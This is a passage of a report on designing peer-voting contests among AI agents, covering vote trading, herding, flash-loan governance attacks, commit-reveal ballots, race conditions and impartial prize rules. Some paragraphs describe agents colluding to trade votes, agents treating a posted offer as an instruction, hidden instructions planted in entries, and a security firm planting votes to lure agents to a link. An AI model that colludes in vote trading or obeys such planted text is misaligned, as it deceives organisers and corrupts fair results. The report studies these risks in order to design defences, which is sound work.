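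The same study found no significant change in how much stake users lent to bots. In *Let's talk about voting bots*, Steve Palmer, a long-time user, describes a later form of the trade, in which investors lend their stake to a bot and it votes for one of their posts every day in return. Li and Palanisamy's test would miss these daily votes because no payment precedes them, though some of the bots also sell individual votes. Palmer writes that these bots came to dominate the site's list of trending posts, and that investors had to post daily to earn the most, whether or not they had anything to say.

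Retaliation on Steem seems to have been a smaller problem than vote selling. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms* that about 9 per cent of downvotes between 2016 and early 2020 were between users who had downvoted each other, and suggested that these might be retaliatory. The true share of retaliatory downvotes is probably lower, because when one user downvotes another and gets a downvote back, both votes count towards the 9 per cent but only the second can be retaliation.

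### How many votes come back by chance

None of the Steem or eBay figures tells an organiser how many returned votes to expect in an honest contest. For random votes, the calculation is simple. Suppose *n* agents each vote for *k* of the other *n* − 1. The chance that Ana votes for Ben is *k*/(*n* − 1), and the chance that Ben votes for Ana is the same. Since they choose independently, the chance that both happen is *k*²/(*n* − 1)². There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of agents, so the expected number of mutual pairs is

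*nk*²/(2(*n* − 1)).

With 60 agents and five votes each, this gives 1,500/118, or 12.7 pairs. About 25 of the 300 votes are returned without any agreement, and 36 per cent of honest agents have at least one vote returned.

Longer circles are even more common. In a three-way circle, Ana votes for Ben, Ben for Cleo and Cleo for Ana. Any three agents can form two such circles, one in each direction, so there are 68,440 possible circles among the sixty agents. Each occurs with probability (5/59)³, so we expect about 42. The same calculation gives about 151 four-way circles.

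Agents that can recognise good work won't vote at random, but this barely changes the number of mutual pairs. If every agent picks its five at random from the twenty best entries, the expected number is 13.2, and all the pairs are among the owners of those entries. Of these owners, 78 per cent have at least one vote returned. An organiser who disqualified every agent in a mutual pair would therefore remove most of the twenty best entries and no others.

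### Banning or discounting returned votes

A gentler ban cancels both votes in a mutual pair and leaves the agents in the contest. If the other votes are random, an agent that trades all five of its votes averages 4.6 votes from the agents it didn't trade with. An honest agent also averages 4.6, because an average of 0.4 of the votes it receives are cancelled when it and another agent happen to vote for each other. The ban removes the gain from a two-way trade and takes few votes from everyone else.

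Traders can get around the ban by forming larger groups. Eleven agents can form a circle in which each votes for the next five. Every member still gets five votes from the group, and no two members vote for each other, so the ban has no effect. A ring of six has only 15 pairs, and if each pair can produce just one vote that counts, the members average two and a half votes from one another instead of five.

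The organiser could also cancel votes that form three-way circles, but a group of sixteen can avoid those by voting in the same pattern. This ban would also cancel about 35 per cent of honest random votes, because they belong to at least one three-way circle. It would not stop an owner from having five agents vote for a sixth, because the sixth never votes back.

One compromise is to discount returned votes. If each counts for half, honest agents lose about 4 per cent of their votes on average, and an agent that trades all five of its votes finishes with about seven. That is usually too few for a prize when third place takes about nine, but it is still two more than an honest agent expects. An agent has little use for the votes it gives away, so it gains from trading as long as the votes it gets back count for something.

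Bans and discounts both give agents a reason not to vote for anyone they know has voted for them. If Ana knows that Ben has voted for her, voting for him would reduce the value of his vote. The better Ben's entry is, the more this distorts the result. The organiser can avoid most of the problem by not showing agents who has voted for them.

### Limits on each pair over time

Agents that compete repeatedly can trade votes across contests. If Ana votes for Ben this week and Ben votes for Ana next week, neither contest contains a mutual pair. Comparing the two weeks would reveal the trade, but even if agents voted at random, about 25 votes from the first contest would be returned in the second.

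Capping how much one account can give another avoids the need to guess which returned votes are innocent. eBay's feedback score counted each trading partner only once, so two friends couldn't build up a reputation by repeatedly selling to each other. In a weekly contest, the organiser might count only one vote from the same owner to the same owner every ten weeks. This would limit a pair of traders to one exchange in that time, but it would also exclude most votes from regular admirers of an owner who consistently did excellent work.

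The cap encourages traders to find new partners or create new accounts, so it works only if the organiser can identify owners reasonably well.

### Assigning judges so that nobody can return the favour

An organiser who assigns the judges can rule out direct exchanges. In the circular draw described earlier, where each agent judges the next five, no two agents judge each other, because the shortest chain of judges that leads back to its starting point has twelve members. Honest agents lose nothing, because the organiser never cancels a vote.

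However, two agents can agree in advance that whichever of them draws the other's entry will give it a high score. The chance that either gets the opportunity is 10 in 59, or 17 per cent, and only one of them can benefit. People might well break such a promise once they know they will get nothing back in that contest, but the arrangement can survive if they meet regularly or pay each other to make up the difference.

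AAAI's decision not to match reviewers who bid on each other's papers has a similar purpose. It does fairly little harm to honest reviewers, since they receive other papers instead. But it will affect many of them, because people who work on the same subject want to read each other's work. If everyone in a field of 400 authors bids on 40 papers at random, each reviewer can expect about four bids in return. Colluders can avoid the rule by bidding in a circle of three, though finding two reliable partners takes more effort than finding one.

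### Paying less for support from the same people

Quadratic funding, the method of sharing out a sponsor's money described earlier, allows a different kind of discount. If two people give *a* and *b* to a project, the project receives

(√*a* + √*b*)² = *a* + *b* + 2√(*ab*).

The donors have already paid *a* + *b*, so the sponsor pays the last term. With more donors, the sponsor pays one such term for each pair. A hundred people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, so at $2 a pair the sponsor pays the $9,900 from the earlier example.

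The organiser can reduce a pair's term when the same two people keep supporting the same projects. The organiser multiplies each of the pair's terms by *M*/(*M* + *S*), where *S* is the sum of √(*ab*) over all the projects they both support and *M* is a limit the organiser chooses. The pair can then never draw more than 2*M* from the sponsor, however many projects they both support. If *M* is $1 and they each give $1 to the same ten projects, the sponsor pays $1.82 instead of $20.

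Two strangers who both like one project lose something under this rule, but much less than a group that always acts together. An attacker can again respond by creating new accounts, since each new pair starts with a fresh allowance. A hundred accounts that each give $1 to one project would still collect $4,950.

In a vote, the organiser could similarly give less weight to supporters whose ballots largely coincide. Any two members of a ring of six have four of their five votes in common. Two honest agents share an average of 0.4 votes if they vote at random, or about 1.25 if both choose from the twenty best entries. This method would miss a simple exchange, because Ana's vote for Ben and Ben's vote for Ana go to different entries. It would also reduce the influence of agents that honestly agree. That may be reasonable if they agree because they run on the same model, since their votes then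 provide less independent information.

### What changes when agents do the trading

A person who wants to trade votes has to find a partner and trust them. An agent can post a public offer that any other agent reading the page can accept, as the 99 comments under one offer in the Circle hackathon suggest. An agent told to win may accept because the trade makes sense, while a more gullible one may treat the text of the offer as an instruction.

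Keeping an agreement to trade votes takes almost no effort. If votes are public, a short program can check every half hour who has voted for its owner's entry and vote for theirs in return. The program doesn't need a language model's agreement, so a model that refuses to collude offers no protection if its owner has written the voting script. The program can also stop voting for accounts that don't return its votes. Steem's bots were already doing most of this before 2019. Agents with wallets can also buy votes, which leaves no returned vote for the organiser to find.

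A maximum on votes still helps, because an agent with five votes can honour only five exchanges, however many offers it receives. Much also depends on whether traders can see each other's votes in time to respond. When votes are hidden, Ana's program can't make its vote conditional on Ben's. It can still vote for Ben as agreed and check afterwards whether he kept his side, but by then it can punish him only by refusing to trade with him in the next contest.

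## Setting the voting window and what voters can see

The timing of a vote and what voters can see affect more than vote exchanges. The organiser has to decide when voting opens, how long it lasts, whether to show running totals, and when to set who may vote and how much weight each voter has.

### Opening the vote after submissions close

Circle counted votes from the second day of its contest, while agents could submit projects until the fifth. An overlap like this favours early entries. Suppose the sixty agents in our contest submit one after another, and each votes only when it submits, for five entries picked at random from those already there. The tenth entry would get about nine votes on average, the thirtieth 3.5 and the last none. The prizes would nearly always go to the first ten or so entries.

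If voting opens only after submissions close, every entry gets the same exposure, but every agent has to visit twice. An agent that recorded nothing about the vote won't return. The organiser can list the voting dates in the heartbeat checklist and also send each agent a direct message. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a version of Moltbook's checklist with instructions for agents to check their messages at every heartbeat but the feed only every few hours, so a message was likely to reach them sooner than a post.

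The organiser should also freeze the entries when voting opens. Otherwise an owner could collect votes for one project and then replace it with another, or add hidden instructions for voters after the organiser has checked the text.

### How long agents need

When a voting window is short, who can vote depends on when each agent wakes. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, found that a new post on Moltbook stayed visible in the feed for roughly five to ten minutes before others buried it. An agent that woke every half hour had between a one-in-six and a one-in-three chance of waking in time to see it. If a voting window lasted ten minutes, a third of the agents on that schedule could vote, compared with 4 per cent of those that wake every four hours. Agents whose owners had written a script to watch for the opening could all vote.

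If the voting window is as long as the longest gap between any agent's wake-ups, every agent wakes at least once, but an agent could miss its only chance to vote if a request fails or a laptop is shut. A full day covers computers that run only during their owners' working hours, and a second day allows for mistakes. Organisations that vote on blockchains have settled on similar periods. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 26 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote through software on how to spend shared money and change shared rules, and found that voting stayed open for days in all of them.

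### Early votes attract more votes

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran the best-known experiment on visible vote totals, published in 2013, on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers planted upvotes and downvotes on randomly chosen comments, so differences in quality could not explain the results. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than an untreated comment, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out.

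Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the planted votes changed how people in the same subgroups voted, and that the team found little evidence that the votes attracted people who were already more generous. Planted upvotes led to herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics or IT. A contest between software projects might therefore have produced little herding among human voters.

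Agents seem to herd more. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents took turns, and some groups saw how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one large group that saw no counts, eight separate groups that saw counts beside titles in random order, and eight that saw the most recommended songs at the top.

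Visible counts shifted every model's recommendations away from those of the group without counts. They also led groups with the same model and the same songs to pick different favourites. When the songs were listed in random order with counts, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the group without counts did, for 12 of the 13 models. When the list was sorted by count, this was true of all 13. Most models showed little preference for titles near the top when there were no counts, so the counts themselves probably mattered more than position.

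Hashemi and colleagues copied this design from an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. By their measure, visible counts distorted the models' choices about nine times as much as people's when the order was random, and four times as much when the list was sorted. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw counts, later downloads moved closer to what people chose independently, but the models showed no consistent movement in that direction.

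The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to real bands and could sample as many songs as they liked. Each group of agents ran on a single model, and agents in a contest with a mixture of models might herd less. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with sorted lists, so newer models may do better than those tested. But an organiser can't count on that, because many owners will choose cheap models.

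In a simple model, a small lead can grow large when agents follow the running totals. Suppose all sixty entries are equally good, and the chance that the next vote goes to an entry is proportional to one plus its current total. After 300 votes, the standard deviation of an entry's total is about 5.4, compared with 2.1 when agents ignore the totals, and the third-placed entry has about 16 votes instead of nine. If an owner plants one vote before the others arrive, her entry starts with twice the weight of any other and can expect about ten further votes instead of five. This effect is much stronger than the 25 per cent found among people, but it explains why an attacker would want to vote early. Zenity Labs voted early in its own campaign to get agents to follow a link. One of its posts received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from accounts the researchers controlled. They ran no comparison without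 the planted votes, so nobody knows how many of the other 21 those votes attracted.

Competitors can also exploit visible totals. An agent in fourth place can see which rivals to deny a vote, and an owner with several accounts can see exactly how many more votes she needs. It is better to hide the totals until voting closes and list the entries in a different random order for each agent. The organiser can still publish how many agents have voted. Feichtinger and colleagues note that interim results can save voters the effort of voting when the outcome is already clear, but this benefit doesn't apply in a contest with a vote quota, because agents have to vote anyway.

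### Why voters wait until the last minute

A visible total also gives some voters a reason to wait. Online auctions provide good evidence of this, because two large sites once ended them differently. An eBay auction ended at a fixed time, while an Amazon auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Both sites let a bidder enter the most she would pay and then raised her bid only as far as necessary to stay ahead, so in principle she could bid just once.

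Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions from late 1999 and early 2000. On eBay, the last bid came in the final five minutes in 40 per cent of computer auctions and 59 per cent of antiques auctions. On Amazon, the figure was about 3 per cent for both categories. Experienced bidders bid later than novices on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that late bidding was a strategy and not just procrastination. The two sites attracted different buyers and sellers, but Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, found in controlled experiments that the ending rule was enough to produce the difference in late bidding.

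Late bidders on eBay mostly wanted to avoid a bidding war. Some antiques experts also waited because other bidders would take an early bid from them as a sign that the item was valuable. Both motives can apply to votes. An owner who holds back the votes from five accounts until the last minute gives her rivals no time to notice and respond, and an agent with a reputation as a good judge may vote late so that others can't copy its choices.

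The analogy is weaker when it comes to how participants can respond. A bidder who loses the lead can offer more money, but an agent that has cast all five votes can do nothing unless the organiser lets it change them. Amazon's remedy would also work badly. If every vote restarted a ten-minute clock, agents could stretch the ending to 50 hours by casting their 300 votes one at a time. Ten minutes is also too short for most agents to wake up and respond. With a half-hour clock, the ending could last more than six days, and if agents could change their votes, voting might never end.

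Feichtinger and colleagues describe another remedy at Lido, a DAO that manages cryptocurrency deposits. Lido holds a second round in which members can only vote against a proposal or switch from supporting it to opposing it. In a peer vote, a round like this would encourage agents to withdraw their support from the leaders. Decentraland, another DAO, has considered ending votes at a random time.

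If the totals are hidden, an agent learns nothing by waiting, so the organiser can keep a fixed deadline. An agent that waits also risks missing the deadline. In Roth and Ockenfels's survey of late bidders, 86 per cent said that at least one auction had closed before their bid arrived. Agents are more punctual than people, but if many of them vote in the same second, the server may not accept every vote.

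### Borrowed votes and the Beanstalk theft

In many DAOs, a member's voting power depends on how many of the organisation's tokens she holds. She can borrow tokens, so it matters when the software measures her holdings, as the theft from Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency, shows. An emergency rule let Beanstalk's members carry out a proposal immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had the support of two thirds of the voting power. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the attacker deposited enough of the currency on 16 April 2022 to submit two proposals.

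The next day the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A borrower must repay a flash loan within the same blockchain transaction, or the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender takes no risk and asks for no collateral. In a single transaction, the attacker used the loan to gain voting power, passed a proposal that emptied Beanstalk's funds, and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

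Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the vote. Members had 24 hours to read a proposal that the attacker had disguised as a donation to Ukraine, but no time to react once it had enough votes. The software also gave borrowed tokens the same weight as tokens members had held for months. In a statement quoted by The Paypers, the project's leaders acknowledged that their vote-counting method did not resist flash loans.

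One answer is to take a snapshot of everyone's holdings at a fixed moment before voting starts. Because a flash loan begins and ends within one transaction, tokens borrowed during the vote don't appear in the earlier snapshot. A similar rule helped Indexed Finance, a DAO that faced two takeover attempts in November 2023. The second attacker bought enough tokens to win a new vote, but had no majority in a vote the members had already started, because the purchase came too late to count. That gave the members some leverage, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

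If the snapshot time is public in advance, an attacker can take out an ordinary loan that spans it. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), a paper on time-weighted snapshots, favours weighting votes by how long members have held their tokens. Suppose the software averages holdings over 30 days, and the blockchain adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. A billion dollars' worth of tokens held for one block would then count as about $4,600. But honest new members would also have little say at first.

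The other defense is to delay execution after a vote so that members can find an attack and stop it. This works only if somebody is watching and has the power to intervene. In 2023 an attacker submitted more than twenty dummy proposals to Synthetify, a largely inactive DAO, to test whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed despite a seven-day voting period.

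In a contest with one vote per agent, a cheater would register a batch of new accounts rather than borrow tokens. The organiser can take her snapshot by closing the list of voters when submissions close, so that nobody who expects to do badly can register fifty supporters during the vote. If she weights votes by reputation, she should fix the weights at the same time. Accounts created in advance will still be on the list, so she also needs the ownership checks described earlier. Waiting a couple of days before paying the prizes gives her time to repeat those checks.

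### Sealing votes with commit-reveal

An organiser who runs the vote on her own server can hide the totals by not publishing them, but voters then have to trust her not to look at the early results or pass them to a friend. On a public blockchain, she can't hide them without some form of encryption. In commit-reveal, voters submit sealed votes and open them only after voting has closed.

Each agent writes down its ballot, adds its own name and a long random string, and puts the text through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text. The agent submits only the code. After voting closes, it sends in the ballot and the random string, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the code matches. The agent can't change its vote after submitting the code, because a different ballot would produce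 a different code.

The random string is essential because there are only about five million ways to choose five entries from 59. Without it, a rival could calculate the code for every possible ballot and see which one matched. Including the agent's name prevents another agent from copying the code and later copying the opened ballot too.

The need for a second visit will probably lose more votes than any other weakness of commit-reveal. An agent that didn't save the random string in its memory files can't open its ballot. If each agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, about 54 of the sixty ballots count in an ordinary one-step vote, but only about 49 count in a two-step commit-reveal vote.

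An agent can also leave its ballot sealed on purpose. If others open theirs first, it can see the totals, and if it voted for a rival that is now just ahead of it, it can withhold that vote by not opening its ballot. This brings back the advantage of waiting until the last minute. The deduction for missing votes described earlier would remove this advantage if it also applied to unopened votes. It wouldn't deter an owner from using a spare account whose entry has no chance of winning, but requiring a deposit that is lost if the ballot stays sealed might. Some systems hide the running totals without requiring voters to return to open their ballots. Feichtinger and colleagues mention one, Cicada, which is expensive to run on Ethereum but cheaper on the networks built on top of it.

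Commit-reveal also makes it easier to sell votes. Ben can send Ana his ballot and random string before voting closes, and Ana's program can check them against his public code before it pays him or votes for his entry in return. If the totals were hidden and Ben had no public code, Ana would have to take his word for how he voted.

The usual remedy is to let voters replace their ballots, so that Ben can show Ana one vote and later cast another. This works only if Ana can't see that he has submitted a new code, which rules out a simple public list of codes. Estonia lets online voters vote again, but *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026), a study of coercion in online elections, reports that about 98 per cent of them voted only once. Repeat voting was highest in the 2021 local election, when 4.5 per cent voted more than once. A buyer can usually assume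 that the vote she saw will stand, and she can make sure of it by paying only for votes cast in the last minute.

None of this stops an owner from selling her agent's password. Researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", programs that buy votes without revealing the trades to other voters, though Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use in 2024. A contest organiser that participants trust will do better to keep the ballots on her own server, publish only the totals, and avoid giving agents proof of how they voted. Commit-reveal is more useful when there is no server or nobody trusts it.

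### Votes that arrive at the same instant

A server can miscount votes even when the totals are hidden. Typically, it checks whether the agent has already voted for the entry and records the vote if not. If two identical requests arrive together, the server may run both checks before it records either vote, and count both. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which operation finishes first. Agents can trigger it easily, since a few lines of code can send twenty requests at once.

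Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, confirmed that its voting system had contained such a fault since the first day. It found about 13,000 duplicate votes on Stack Overflow alone, nearly all of which seemed to be accidents. The company decided to delete duplicates daily because a complete fix might have slowed the site down. HackerOne's *How a Race Condition Vulnerability Could Cast Multiple Votes* describes a similar fault in software for using World ID, the proof-of-personhood service mentioned earlier. An attacker could have cast 20 votes on a site that relied on that software to limit each person to one.

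The similar fault on Moltbook mentioned earlier is less certain, because the report came from a post on the site and not from its operators. The posts there with more than half a million upvotes could be the result of such a fault or of many fake accounts. Zenity Labs did document a related problem on Moltbook, where a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first. An agent that forgets its earlier visit and upvotes the same post again ends up with no vote.

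The server can avoid both problems by checking and recording each vote in a single indivisible step. The database can enforce this by refusing a second vote from the same agent for the same entry. But that doesn't enforce the limit of five votes. An agent that has already cast four could send votes for two different entries at the same moment, and the server might accept both because it counted four each time. The simplest solution is for each agent to send all five votes as one ballot that replaces any earlier one, so sending the same ballot twice changes nothing. The server also has to remove the old ballot from the totals, which the software of one DAO, Keep3r Network, didn't do until somebody reported the error.

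### A timetable for sixty agents

The whole contest can run in nine and a half days.

| Hours from the start | What happens | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–120 | Agents submit and revise their entries. The server accepts no votes. | Five days, as in Circle's contest |
| 120–132 | The organiser freezes the entries and the list of voters, looks for accounts with a common owner, and announces the vote. | Agents that wake every four hours have three chances to read the announcement |
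| 132–180 | Agents send in their ballots and may replace them. Totals stay hidden. | Two full days give agents in every time zone a second chance |
| 180–228 | The organiser publishes a provisional result, recounts the ballots and hears objections. She then pays the prizes. | Owners have two days to report a problem before the money is gone |

If the organiser assigns judges, she runs the draw in the twelve hours before voting, when she has the complete list of entries. During the 48-hour vote, an agent on a half-hour schedule wakes 96 times and one on a four-hour schedule wakes 12 times, so both have many chances to vote. Halfway through, at hour 156, the server sends a message to every agent that has not yet submitted a full ballot. Entries remain provisional until their agents have voted, and the deduction applies to any votes still missing at hour 180.

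If the contest runs on a public blockchain and needs commit-reveal, the organiser should add another 48 hours for opening the ballots. Agents have to visit once more, and they need as much time for that as they had to vote.

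## Turning votes into winners

When voting closes, the organiser has sixty ballots and three prizes. As the earlier examples showed, giving the prizes to the three entries with the most votes rewards agents for voting for hopeless entries instead of close rivals. If the organiser asks for scores instead, giving the prizes to the entries with the highest scores rewards agents for marking rivals down.

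### Do people mark their rivals down?

The best field evidence comes from Threadless, a company that runs weekly T-shirt design contests. Designers rate one another's work anonymously from zero to five stars, and the company picks the winners from among the top-rated designs. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed 38 million ratings from 511 contests. Because designers often rated in weeks when they had no entry of their own, the study could compare how the same person rated with and without a stake, and how competitors and non-competitors rated the same design.

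On average, competitors were 0.8 percentage points less likely than non-competitors to give a design zero stars. But the effect of competing depended on skill, which Riedl and colleagues measured by the ratings of a designer's earlier work. Competing made almost no difference to how two designers of average skill rated each other. The most skilled designers were up to six percentage points more likely to give each other zero stars when they were competing, and they were lenient towards designers who posed no threat.

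This got worse when Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005. Competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a zero, relative to non-competitors. They still gave fewer zeros overall than non-competitors, so an organiser who looked only at average scores would not have noticed the problem.

Small biases changed results. Riedl and colleagues estimate that without sabotage a different design would have won 12 per cent of contests, and the top three would have changed in 48 per cent. Threadless also let designers rate their own work, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars. These self-ratings changed the winner in only 1.4 per cent of contests, probably because nearly everyone rated themselves this way.

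A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), people drew pictures and judged one another's. The 144 participants submitted each picture to an exhibition of their choice and scored three other pictures from 0 to 10, according to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. In one version of the game, every picture accepted by an exhibition earned a fixed reward. In the other, the successful artists shared the reward, so each extra winner reduced what the others earned.

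Sharing the reward led some reviewers to mark down pictures competing with their own for the same exhibition, and it reduced agreement among reviewers. Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from outsiders and found that the stricter selection had not raised the average quality of the exhibited pictures, because reviewers had also rejected more good ones. However, competition did make the pictures more varied and innovative.

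### A bonus for agreeing with the others

In its 2013 trial, the US National Science Foundation had each applicant rank seven rival proposals. A proposal earned the most points for a first place and fewer for each place below it. To discourage dishonest reviews, the foundation gave each applicant's own proposal a bonus, which was larger the more closely her ranking matched the other reviewers'. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari had suggested the idea in 2009 for allocating telescope time.

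The bonus discourages applicants from ranking a strong rival last, since the other reviewers will probably put that rival near the top. But it also penalizes honest disagreement. If an applicant thinks an unusual proposal is the best of her seven but expects everyone else to rank it fifth, she earns a bigger bonus by ranking it fifth too. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* compares this to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. It also acknowledges that removing the bonus might be worse, because applicants could then mark rivals down without penalty.

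Mattei and colleagues call the results of the trial encouraging, but the rule is hard to defend in theory. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, point out that the foundation deliberately let the reviews an applicant wrote affect her own chances, which makes it very hard to prove anything about her incentives. The alternative is an impartial rule, under which her reviews can't affect her own chances.

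### Why an impartial rule can't always pick the favourite

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only competitors, they vote for each other, and the rule has to pick one winner. Say it picks Ana. If Ben then withdraws his vote, an impartial rule can't let that change his own result, so Ana still wins, although Ben now has the only vote. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) uses this argument to show that an impartial rule that involves no chance must sometimes pick someone with no votes.

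Adding prizes doesn't help unless everyone gets one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compete for two prizes. If nobody votes, one of them goes without a prize, say Cleo. Considering only votes for Cleo, there are four possible cases, since Ana and Ben can each vote for her or not. In the three cases where Cleo has a vote, nobody else has any, so a sensible rule should give her a prize. Across the four cases, the rule awards eight prizes. Cleo gets three, so Ana and Ben must get five between them.

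But Ana's own vote can't affect whether she wins. For a given vote by Ben, if she wins when she votes for Cleo, she also wins when she doesn't, so she wins in an even number of the four cases. The same is true of Ben. Two even numbers can't add up to five, so no such rule exists. Alon and colleagues prove this for any number of competitors, as long as there are fewer prizes than competitors.

Fischer and Klimm cite earlier results showing that, even when everyone must vote, an impartial rule without chance may have to pick an entry with a single vote over one that everybody else voted for. An organiser who wants an impartial rule has to use some randomness or let the number of winners vary.

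### Drawing lots before counting

The simplest way to use chance is to assign each agent to one of two groups by coin toss. The organiser counts only the first group's votes and gives the prize to the agent in the second group with the most. Agents in the first group can't win, so no agent's vote affects its own chances.

Alon and colleagues prove that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular entry. That entry has a 50% chance of landing in the half that can win, and if it does, about half its voters will be in the half that votes. The guarantee is this low because it has to cover the worst case, a contest with only one vote.

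No impartial rule, meaning one where an agent's own vote can't affect its chance of winning, can guarantee a winner with more than half the highest vote count on average. Suppose Ana and Ben vote for each other. At least one of them, say Ana, wins no more than half the time. If Ana withdraws her vote, her chance of winning stays the same, even though she has now received the only vote. The winner therefore averages at most half a vote, while the highest count is one.

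Fischer and Klimm found a rule that reaches this limit. The organiser shuffles the agents into a random order and makes the first one the provisional leader, with a count of zero. She then goes through the others in order, counting each newcomer's votes from agents earlier in the order, except the current leader. If that count is at least as high as the leader's, the newcomer takes the lead, and any vote it received from the old leader is added to its count. Whoever leads at the end wins. The organiser looks at an agent's vote only once that agent can no longer win.

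In the three-person contest from the start of the report, Ana nominated Ben and Cleo, Ben nominated Cleo, and Cleo thought Ben deserved to win. Under a simple count, Cleo did better by not nominating him. Under Fischer and Klimm's rule, she wins in three of the six possible orders whether she nominates him or not. If she leaves her ballot blank, she gains nothing and hurts Ben, who wins in two orders instead of three. Ana, whom nobody nominated, wins in the other.

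The guarantee of one half has a short proof. Suppose the most popular entry has nine votes. In a random order, it is equally likely to come after any number of its voters, from none to all nine. If it comes after six of them, either it takes the lead with six votes or the current leader already has at least six. Since the leader's count never falls, the winner has at least six votes. Averaged over the ten equally likely cases, the winner has at least four and a half votes, which is half of nine.

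Real contests should do better than this guarantee. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that the guarantee rises to two thirds if every agent casts exactly one vote. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) reports that it approaches three quarters when the most popular entry has many votes.

But the rule awards only one prize, and running it three times in a row would not be impartial. An agent could improve its chances by voting for its strongest rival in the first round, even if it preferred someone else, because a win would take that rival out of the later rounds.

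### Three groups of twenty

To award several prizes, the organiser can divide the agents at random into groups, let each agent vote only for entries outside its own group, and give each group a fixed number of prizes. In our contest, this could mean three groups of twenty with one prize each. Alon and colleagues show that as the number of prizes grows, the winners under a rule of this kind can have nearly as many votes in total as the winners under a simple count. With only three prizes, the gap may be larger.

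If sixty entries are split at random into three groups of twenty and each group picks one winner, the three best entries all win only 23 per cent of the time, even if the agents judge perfectly, because at least two of the three usually land in the same group. There are 34,220 ways to choose three entries from sixty, and 8,000 of them (20 × 20 × 20) take one from each group.

Dollar Partition reduces this loss by using the votes to set how many prizes each group gets. Its name comes from an older economics problem about how partners should divide a dollar according to one another's opinions.

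1. The organiser divides the agents at random into groups of equal size.
2. Each agent judges some entries outside its own group and divides one point among them.
3. The organiser adds up each group's points. A group's share of all the points, multiplied by the number of prizes, is its quota.
4. If the quotas aren't whole numbers, a lottery rounds each of them up or down, so that the total is right and each group gets its quota on average.
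5. Within each group, the prizes go to the entries with the most points.

An agent always gives away exactly one point, all of it to other groups, so it can't change its group's quota or its own rank within the group.

Suppose every agent can recognise the three best entries and divides its one point equally among those from other groups. The sixty agents hand out 60 points for three prizes, so each prize corresponds to 20 points. If group A has two of the best entries, group B has one and group C has none, A's agents give their 20 points to B, and B's agents give their 20 to A. C's agents split their points among all three entries, giving 13.3 to A and 6.7 to B. A ends up with 33.3 points and B with 26.7, so their quotas are 1.67 and 1.33 prizes. Each group gets one prize, and the third goes to A with a probability of two thirds, in which case all three of the best entries win.

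| Where the three best entries fall | Chance | How many of them win with one prize per group | How many win under Dollar Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 23% | 3 | 3 |
| Two in one group, one in another | 67% | 2 | 3 (two times in three) or 2 |
| All in one group | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Dollar Partition picks all three of the best entries 68 per cent of the time in this example. It can't pick all three when they are in the same group, because that group's agents have to give their twenty points to entries in other groups.

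The rule needs the lottery in the fourth step because agents could manipulate the result if a leftover prize simply went to the group with the largest fraction. Suppose the quotas were 1.45 for A, 1.08 for B and 0.47 for C, so that the leftover prize would go to C. If an agent in A had given its whole point to C, it could move the point to B, which would change B's quota to 1.13 and C's to 0.42. A would then have the largest fraction and get the prize. The first version of Dollar Partition had no such lottery, and Mattei and colleagues note that it could instead award as many extra prizes as there were groups.

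Dollar Partition also has a weakness that fixed quotas don't. If one entry is so good that every agent outside its group gives it a full point, the group gets two prizes, and the second goes to the entry with the next most points among the other nineteen, however poor it is. Each agent also has to give away a full point, so an agent that drew five bad entries can't report that they are all bad.

### How much accuracy the groups cost

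*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* tested the exact version in simulations modelled on the National Science Foundation's trial. A typical setting had 130 proposals in four groups, with 30 winners. Each simulated reviewer ranked several proposals according to a true order, with random mistakes.

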